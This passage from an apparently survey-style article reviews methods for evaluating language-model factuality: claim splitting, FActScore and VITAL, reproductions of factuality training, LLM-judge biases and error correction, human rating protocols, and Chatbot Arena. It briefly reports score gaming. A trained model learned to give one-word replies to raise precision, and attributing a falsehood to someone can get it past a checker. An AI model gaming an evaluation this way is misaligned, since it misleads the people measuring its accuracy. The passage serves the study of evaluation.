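Splitting can change what a sentence asserts. "Some historians suspect that the delegates signed under duress" may become "The delegates signed under duress", and a careful answer is then marked wrong for a claim it doesn't contain. Attributions are harder to handle. If the splitter removes "The company says" from "The company says that its drug prevents migraine", the checker judges whether the drug works. If the splitter keeps those words, the checker judges only whether the company said so, and a model could get any falsehood past the check by attributing it to someone. Liu and colleagues include provenance among their qualifiers,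 so the attribution stays attached to the claim and is marked separately.

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) measured a related loss by having four language models split 1,000 news items into claims and counting how many of the names, dates and figures appeared in at least one claim. The averages ranged from 82% to 95%. Asking the models to try again with a list of what they had left out raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84% to almost 100%, but the small Qwen3-8B only from 83% to 88%. Their check on hedging and reporting language gave 0.95 to 0.97, but it relies on a list of 27 verbs, so it can't detect the loss of "possibly" or "in some patients".

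Splitting an answer into claims also removes the links between them. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes one claim about the database and another about the website. Both can be true even if the website failed for another reason, so checking them separately doesn't test whether the crash caused the outage.

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when splitting a claim removes context. Small open models checked claims by looking separately for who, what, when, where, why and how, and then combining the findings. On the short claims in FEVER, this lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model also compared the evidence it had collected with the full claim. In the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting lowered accuracy,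 this last comparison recovered about half of the loss. Short claims have little to gain from splitting, as MiniCheck's results also suggest. Splitting makes more sense for long answers, but the verifier should still see the sentence that a claim came from.

### True claims that add up to a false paragraph

FActScore checks each claim separately, so it can give a perfect score to a paragraph that mixes facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) demonstrates this by asking models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia, and supplying passages that could come from any of these people's pages. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a different Dick Hanley, from American football. No such person existed, but the paragraph's FActScore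 is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

Their repair, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. A biography of "John Hemming" that combined three men scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. When people applied both metrics, D-FActScore was 8 to 16% lower for two open models. ChatGPT kept namesakes apart much better even then, and today's models probably mix them up less often. But FActScore would still not detect this mistake, or a true figure attached to the wrong year or company.

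### A wrong answer among twenty right details

Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and the model answers "nine" and adds 19 correct details about the planets. Its factual precision is 95%, because 19 of its 20 claims are correct, even though it answered the question wrongly.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much such an error matters to the usual scores. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong. In an answer about Geronimo, for instance, "Apache" became "Sioux". Their VITAL metrics have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, and then score only the vital ones. For recall, the model draws up a list of facts from source documents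 and marks which of them a good answer must include. These are the results, in percent, for questions with a single right answer:

| Score | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

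FActScore fell only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, while precision on vital claims fell 24. The yes-or-no test in the last row flagged nine in ten of the corrupted answers, but also 45% of the originals, though some of those originals may have contained errors.

For open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", the benefit almost disappears. A wrong key fact lowered precision on vital claims from 82.7% to 75.4%, and FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8%. The language model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in such an answer as vital, and it isn't obvious what the most important fact about Washington is. GPT-4o wrote, altered, ranked and graded all the answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would call the same claims vital.

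### What the answer leaves out

Deleting the key fact did not lower FActScore at all, because a metric that checks the claims in an answer cannot detect a missing one. F1@K does not solve this. Its recall compares the number of supported claims with a preset number, so twenty facts about a drug's history count as much as twenty about its side effects. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticises such preset numbers as coarse and potentially unreliable. One alternative it tests is asking a language model directly what information is missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compiles reference facts from retrieved sources, weights them by relevance and salience, and checks how many of them the answer covers.

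To check whether an answer is complete, a person or a model must first decide which facts it should contain. If that list is too demanding, it barely separates good answers from damaged ones. In the VITAL experiment, 87% of the original answers to open-ended questions lacked at least one fact that the language model had called vital, compared with 91% of the answers from which the model had deleted the key fact.

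Even a perfect list would miss some errors. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about how an everyday object reached its modern form, where an answer can name every milestone correctly but put them in the wrong order. The paper proposes also recording the order, grouping and importance of the facts, but notes that automatic judges do not grade such structures reliably.

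### Do models trained on these scores become more accurate?

Developers also use claim-by-claim scores to train models. A model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several teams have reported large gains in factuality this way, each with its own base model, test questions and metric. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH).

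They began with each method's original set-up and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME did make biographies more factual, with a FActScore of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. But its developers had also claimed that the model stayed as helpful, and it won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. FactAlign's published model beat its base model by 2.7 points of F1@100, but the team's own version, trained without part of the original data, scored 2.6 points below its starting point.

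For a fair comparison, they then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the five methods. They tested it on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-form prompts, one of which asks for biographies. They graded the long answers with VeriScore, with K fixed at 20 for biographies and 19 for the other set. The last column of the table counts only claims relevant to the prompt, and precision is averaged over all biographies.

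| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the best precision because its model had learned to reply with a word or a short sentence. F1@K is meant to keep such short replies from scoring well, and here it does. The only real improvement that was statistically significant is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column. On the short questions, no method was significantly better than the untrained model, and on one of the two sets FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

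The methods may still work. The team trained one small model once per method, with less compute than the original projects used, and larger models may respond differently. But the developers' own figures are now much weaker evidence.

The study also measured how much the score changes when the model stays the same. About two fifths of the long replies contained true but irrelevant claims, which VeriScore counts in the model's favor. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other prompts. Two runs of VeriScore on the same replies extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. When the team checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Switching the evidence source therefore changed precision more than training did for the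 methods that produced long replies, all of which were within 7 points of the untrained model.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50), and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its mistakes therefore mostly make answers look less accurate than they are, and will lower scores most for models that write about obscure subjects, where a search finds little.

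## When can one language model be trusted to grade another?

In claim-by-claim checking, a language model reads evidence and gives a verdict on each claim. Many evaluators instead have a model grade the whole answer. Such a judge costs far less than a human rater, and unlike a word-overlap metric, it can recognize that "the Austrian capital" is Vienna. It also makes mistakes, and few researchers check how often. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

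### How a judge works

A judge's prompt sets out the criteria and the form of the verdict. For the treaty example, the prompt could be:

> Compare the candidate answer with the reference answer. Write CORRECT if they agree on what the question asks, and INCORRECT if they do not. Ignore style and length. Give your reason in one sentence before the verdict.
>
> Question: When did the delegates sign the treaty?
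>
> Reference answer: 4 May 1998.
>
> Candidate answer: After long and patient negotiations, they signed it in Vienna on 4 May 1989.

A good judge model would output something like "The candidate gives the year as 1989, but the reference gives 1998. INCORRECT." A program then reads the last word and adds that verdict to the count.

This prompt grades one answer at a time. Other judges see two answers and pick the better one. That is useful for ranking models, but it can't produce an error rate, because one answer wins even if both give the wrong year.

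A judge can also give a score instead of a yes or no. Gharsallah and colleagues' prompt defines each number from 1 ("mostly factually incorrect or misleading") to 5 (entirely accurate and complete), so a 3 can mean errors, omissions or both. Scores also depend on the scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Most of this shift came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because judges treat its zero as "neutral" instead of "halfway".

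The most important choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer. A judge that has one only needs to compare two texts. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro only a question and an answer, and has it score correctness from 0 to 1. For the treaty, that judge would have to know the year from its training, and if it had learned the wrong year, it would accept the error. In the refund example, more knowledge would not help a judge that sees only the agent's closing message, and a confident message can mislead it.

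### Pairs with one right answer

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one without a reference answer. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions on college subjects, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. For each question it got right only some of the time, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers come from the same model, their style gives few clues about which is right. The judge sees each of the 350 pairs twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score 0%, and one that guessed but chose the same answer both times would score 50%.

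On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and o3-mini, the best model in the study, scored 80.9%. Some current models do much better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, but only 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures come from a held-out quarter of its JudgeBench pairs and its own procedure, so they aren't strictly comparable with the older ones. Small judges are still weak. In *VERA* (2026), judges trained for grading reached 57.2% with 8 billion parameters and 62.1% with 14 billion.

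Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differed more within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions, while in coding it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%. When the team built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers, that model's judging accuracy fell to 44.8%. Without a reference answer, a judge is therefore least reliable on the questions it would get wrong itself.

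LLMBar, another test from 2024, has 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction better, and some of the worse outputs are written to mislead the judge by looking better than they are. On these misleading pairs, the two *VERA* judges scored 65.0% and 70.2%, while the best other training method at each model size scored 59.6% and 57.1%. LLMBar tests whether a judge notices that an answer ignored the instruction, so a good score is only weak evidence that the judge can assess factual accuracy.

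### Order, length and self-preference

JudgeBench shows each pair of answers in both orders because many judges favor the answer in a particular position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured this bias in small open models. Swapping the two answers changed 17 to 38% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 32 to 50% on JudgeBench. Repeating the original order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so the changes came from the swap rather than random variation.

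In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that compared two answers in one prompt changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the order of the answers was swapped. A different kind of model, which scores each answer separately, changed its verdict on only 0.02%. But on one benchmark that model's accuracy was 58.1%, exactly what it would have scored by always choosing the first option, so stable verdicts are not evidence that a judge is accurate. The usual remedy for a pairwise judge is to run both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of comparisons.

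In the best-known measurement of length bias, from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers by rephrasing their content without adding information. Judges built on Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the longer version more than 90% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but a preference for length can also come from the labels that developers use to tune a judge. Cao and colleagues found that the longer answer tended to have the better label in the Nectar dataset and the worse label in PPE Best-of-K. A judge tuned to match Nectar's labels would therefore learn to reward length.

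Recent evidence that language models grade their own answers too generously is weaker than commonly assumed. In *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of religious advice whose top score is +1, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave its own answers an average of 0.119, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave them 0.087, a gap of 0.032. Gemini was also 0.013 more generous than Claude to a model from OpenAI, so only about 0.02 of the gap looks like self-preference, and it didn't change Gemini's rank. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared grades from several language models with those from legal experts and found no leniency towards models from the grader's own company. Each grader agreed least with the experts on those models.

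One result suggests the opposite. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models grade answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's grading errors were wrong answers it accepted as correct. The researchers suspect that it favours its own provider's models, but because all the answers came from Gemini, their data can't distinguish this from general leniency.

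### Planted errors

Researchers also test judges with planted errors, as they did with the older metrics. The FBI benchmark (2024) has 2,400 deliberately worsened answers in 22 categories. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, the judges of the time missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average, and did better when given a reference answer.

Gharsallah's team, at the French research institute EURECOM, wanted to know whether scores also fall in step with the damage. A pipeline produces their five versions of each reference answer, labelled A0 (correct) to A4 (mostly wrong):

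1. A language model paraphrases the reference. This is A0.
2. A grammatical parser marks the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and descriptions, and a filter removes those that share a word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. A program divides them into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
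5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods. Each version builds on the one before, so A1 has one group of errors and A4 has all four.

One question asks which country the United States won its independence from. A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence to 5 August, A2 changes the year to 1781, A3 describes the national holiday as "an unofficial event", and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

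To check the pipeline, a human expert wrote the same five versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the 100 pairs without knowing which version was the expert's. Almost every A0 pair was a tie. Of the other 80 pairs, 82.5% were also ties, and the evaluators preferred opposite versions in only two. On a scale from −1 (expert better) to +1 (pipeline better), the average was 0.125. The pipeline's errors are therefore about as good as an expert's. However, the evaluators' agreement beyond chance was low (kappa 0.11), and the check does not establish that the four steps are equally large.

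The team then scored 500 answers to 100 questions. Six open models judged them using the reference and the 1-to-5 scale. The main alternative was factual correctness, a RAGAS toolkit metric that splits both the answer and the reference into claims and checks each set against the other. If the reference says that delegates signed a treaty in Vienna on 4 May 1998 and the answer differs only in giving the year as 1989, each text has two claims and one of them matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The variant described earlier uses less compute because an entailment classifier compares the claims instead of a language model.

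| Method | Pearson correlation with damage | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS factual correctness, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with an entailment classifier, two versions | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

A perfect metric would reach −1 in both columns, but a Pearson correlation of −1 also requires the score to fall by equal amounts. The RAGAS score dropped from about 1 to 0.2, as it should when the pipeline has replaced 80% of the facts. Scores from Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, changed much less.

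The claim-splitting methods clearly tracked the damage better, but the experiments date from 2025 and the models used as judges are now well behind the best available. The test also suits these methods, because it defines damage as the number of altered facts, and RAGAS counts facts. In the independence example, A1 to A3 all still name Britain. A judge that gave all three the same mark for answering the question would do badly on this test, though many users would agree with that mark.

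### Where judges do well

Current judges are very accurate when the prompt includes the right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, together with the verified solutions. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst combination reached 92.7%. Lower reasoning effort made no difference. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, they averaged only about 64%. The overall figure is also somewhat inflated, because the study used the majority verdict as the gold label wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, so a mistake shared by all the judges counted as correct.

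Judges with similar accuracy can distort a score in opposite directions. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers, compared with 52.4% with the most detailed prompt. If a judge errs on 3.5% of answers, always by accepting wrong ones, the model under test will look 3.5 percentage points more accurate than it is.

The direction of a judge's errors matters most when an answer has to pass several checks. *Legal Research Bench* grades answers against lists of criteria and fails an answer that misses any of them. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of criteria at random, 40% of flawless answers would fail a list of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most with the experts (kappa 0.726), but the benchmark uses GPT-5.4 (0.715) as its judge because that model's errors were more balanced. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected about 1.3 criteria for each one it wrongly accepted,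 compared with more than three for the Gemini and Claude judges. It passed 66.3% of criteria, close to the experts' 67.7%.

Pass-or-fail decisions are also easier for a model to make than fine grades. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans on 85.5% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B did no worse at about a hundredth of the price. The expensive judges were slightly better at ranking proofs by quality. Their correlation with the human scores was up to 0.715, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

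Judges can also be good enough to compare models even when they give different absolute scores. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) regraded three models' answers to 615 questions with judges from three companies, and the comparison between the models held.

Facts are much harder to judge without a reference. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed about which was more harmful in 91.5% of comparisons, but about which was more factually accurate in only 64.2%, where chance is 50%. Using several judges can cancel out individual quirks, but their agreement needs the same scrutiny as agreement between people. Two judges in *ContextAdapt* (2026) gave the same verdict 90.8% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only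 0.45.

### Correcting the count

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, a formula from medical screening can correct its count. Here sensitivity is another name for the judge's recall of wrong answers, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 17% of answers as wrong:

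$$\frac{0.17 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 0.10$$

The true error rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right answers, for a total of 170 flags, which is the observed 17%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give a confidence interval for the corrected score. In their main example, the judge labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones correctly. The share of answers it marks correct overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. The judge's errors also shrink a real difference of 10 points between two models to 6.

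To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the answers the judge has graded, including enough right and wrong answers to measure both. Lee and colleagues calculate that when their example judge accepts 30% of answers, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. They suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

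Those human labels could also measure the error rate directly. In the example with 17% flagged, 200 randomly chosen answers would include about 20 wrong ones. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of further answers. Counting the errors among the 200 labelled answers gives a margin of about 4 points, so using the judge doesn't make the estimate more precise.

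A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the corrected estimate can beat direct human grading. At 90% on both, the corrected estimate is better only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

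### When the correction breaks

The correction saves more work if one labelled sample serves for many models. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even when the models have different error rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If they change, the formula magnifies the difference. Suppose the judge in the earlier example has a specificity of only 0.85 on a new model, whose true error rate is also 10%. The judge now flags 21.5% of answers, and correcting this with the old figures gives an estimated error rate of 16.4%.

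Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means a useless judge and 1 a perfect one.

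| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one labelled sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate samples removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the accuracy in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. It relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. In this case, it identified the right leader but exaggerated the lead.

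The shared correction can also fail when the judge seems to treat both models alike. On the mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and Fiedler couldn't rule out that the judge graded both equally well. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for every model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between models. This requires human labels for each model's answers, which removes much of the saving expected from using a judge.

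## How do people rate accuracy, and how far do they agree?

Evaluators need human labels to validate any automatic metric and to correct a judge's count. The quality of these labels depends on who the raters are, how long they have and what the evaluator asks them. Two careful people can give different answers to "How accurate is this?", so evaluators have developed more specific tasks.

### What the rater does

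Several of these methods come from research on machine translation. The simplest is a rating scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), raters compared each translated passage with its source and scored it from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). This is quick, but a score of 4 doesn't record what was wrong, or whether the fault was in the meaning or the grammar.

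In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. As with model judges, the winner can still be false.

Raters using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU projects, highlight each faulty stretch of text and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation slip 0.1 and a matter of taste 0. Raters mark at most five errors per passage, and a passage too garbled to annotate gets 25 points. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the translation systems well while keeping their ranking stable. A wrong drug dose and a wrong middle name could each add 5 points, because the weight doesn't estimate harm. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024)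 applied the idea to chatbot-style answers to 698 questions, with experts marking and explaining the faulty parts.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defines Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a protocol for rating grounding. The rater first decides whether a statement is understandable in its context. "It ended in 1998" passes only if the context makes clear what "it" is. The rater then decides whether the statement would hold with "According to this source" in front of it, ignoring anything they already know about the subject.

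HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers against checklists that physicians write in advance for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and the grader marks only whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Physicians therefore make many of the judgments when they write the checklist. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's writers chose and weighted the criteria by hand, without a stated link to medical evidence. If so, graders could agree perfectly on whether an answer meets a criterion even when no guideline supports that criterion.

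### Two protocols applied to the refund

Suppose the agent in the refund example replies, "The airline accepts requests for 90 days after the ticket's issue. I have filed yours." It cites the airline's bereavement page, which still gives the 90-day rule, but the airline now refuses requests made after travel. The airline's system also has no request from this traveller. One rater applies AIS using the cited page. Another marks errors in the style of MQM and can check the current policy and the airline's records.

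| Statement | AIS | Error marking |
|---|---|---|
| The airline accepts requests for 90 days | Supported | Major accuracy error, 5 points |
| "I have filed yours" | Not supported, because the page doesn't mention this request | Major accuracy error, 5 points |

The developer can learn from the AIS verdict on the first statement that the agent read the page correctly and the mistake is in the page, while the traveller can learn from the error marking that the rule is wrong. If the request had gone through, the second rater would not have marked the second error, but the AIS verdict on the second statement would be the same, because a policy page can't support a statement about one traveller's file.

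Both raters would probably overlook a missing warning that the airline needs a death certificate, but a checklist could include it.

### The same scale in different hands

Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and professional translators rate the same Chinese-to-English translations on the 0-to-6 scale. Eight of the translations were by machines and two by people. The crowd workers' averages ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, and they ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, and they ranked both human translations above all the machine ones. The crowd's averages were noisier because each passage got one crowd rating and three professional ones.

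A separate group of professionals marked errors with MQM, and their ranking matched that of the first professionals except for one tie. For English to German, the two professional rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring systems. The choice of raters therefore affected the ranking much more than the choice between a scale and error marking. But MQM also showed what was wrong. For instance, accuracy errors made up 3.71 of the 5.03 penalty points for the best Chinese-to-English machine system.

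Agreement between MQM raters depends heavily on how it is measured. For Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German ratings, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a pairwise agreement of 0.584, well above that of rating scales. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.208 for whole passages and a Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, of 0.456 for the highlighted text. One reason for low figures is that raters mark different stretches of text for the same error. If one highlights "1989" and another "on 4 May 1989", a strict comparison counts a disagreement even though both found the same mistake.

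### Crowd workers and experts on long answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. These experts read two answers to a question from Reddit, chose the better one and explained why in a paragraph. Some pairs had two human answers, and others had one human answer and one from the now long-obsolete GPT-3. The team collected 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

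It then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had rated answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and crowd workers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd workers. Crowd workers put more weight on conciseness and specific detail. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

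Two of the experts' comments suggest what a crowd worker could miss. One expert objected to an answer about blood clots because blood thinners cannot break clots down. Another preferred the fuller of two answers about baldness but noted that both left out genetics. The WebGPT crowd workers mostly judged facts by looking for support in retrieved documents, so they could have caught the first error only if a document covered it, and they would have been unlikely to notice that genetics was missing.

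Song's later thesis, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* (2025), concludes that crowd workers "often fail to detect factual errors that experts reliably identify". The 2023 comparison supports this only indirectly, because the two groups rated different questions and the team counted what raters mentioned rather than what they missed. *LongEval* (2023) provides more direct evidence from a test with errors planted in summaries. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master's" qualification and high approval ratings gave the right verdict 62% of the time (kappa 0.15), while freelancers with professional writing experience did so 90% of the time (kappa 0.71). The freelancers were not specialists in the subject of each summary, so careful reading may explain as much of the gap between crowd and expert as knowledge does.

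The experts also disagreed with each other, with kappa ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different weight each expert gave to qualities such as completeness and clarity. They recommend rating these qualities separately instead of asking which answer is better overall.

None of the 12 automatic metrics tested came close to human agreement. On the experts' pairs, ROUGE picked the preferred answer 58% of the time and a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences did so 69% of the time, while two experts agreed 80% of the time. Always picking the longer answer scored 68%. The metrics did better when people judged a narrower question. On 149 WebGPT pairs that people had compared for factuality alone, QAFactEval was right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for picking the longer answer. Today's judges are much stronger than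 these metrics, but anyone testing one against human preferences should still check that it beats always picking the longer answer.

### What a vote in the Arena measures

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, produces the best-known public ranking of chatbots by human preference. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of the two answers, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early form of the site, in which voters were unpaid and didn't have to register. Under the rules reproduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), voters were to choose "the better one" and had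 to decide for themselves what that meant.

A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the expected share of wins for model A depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of its decided contests with B, not that A is right more often. A visitor who doesn't know the date of the treaty may well prefer three tidy paragraphs with the wrong year to one line with the right year. Visitors can mark both answers as bad, but that only helps when they notice the errors.

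Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that an assertive style also changed how many factual errors crowd workers thought an answer contained.

The Arena's operators introduced a correction for style in 2024. They added the differences in length and formatting (headings, lists and bold text) to the model that produces the ratings:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta \cdot (\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B)$$

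Here θ is a model's strength and β is the effect of style, which the operators estimate from the votes. Ranking by θ alone estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. This can't correct for anything the formula leaves out, such as a confident tone. It may also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

Other criticisms concern which models get tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result, and that the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If ten equally good variants are each rated with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 15 points too high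 on average. The operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that letting a company test more variants than a rival was not unfair, because every company was free to submit more models. That answers the complaint about access, but the highest of ten scores is still inflated unless the chosen variant is rated again with new votes.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that the site's filters are better at catching bots than at telling careless votes from careful ones. In its experiments on 55,000 published votes, making 10% of them poor in quality could move a model by up to five places in the ranking.

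*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This is about right for facts that users don't know, so an Arena rating should not be used as an accuracy score. The claim is too sweeping for prompts where users can check the result, for example by running code.

### Journalists rate news answers

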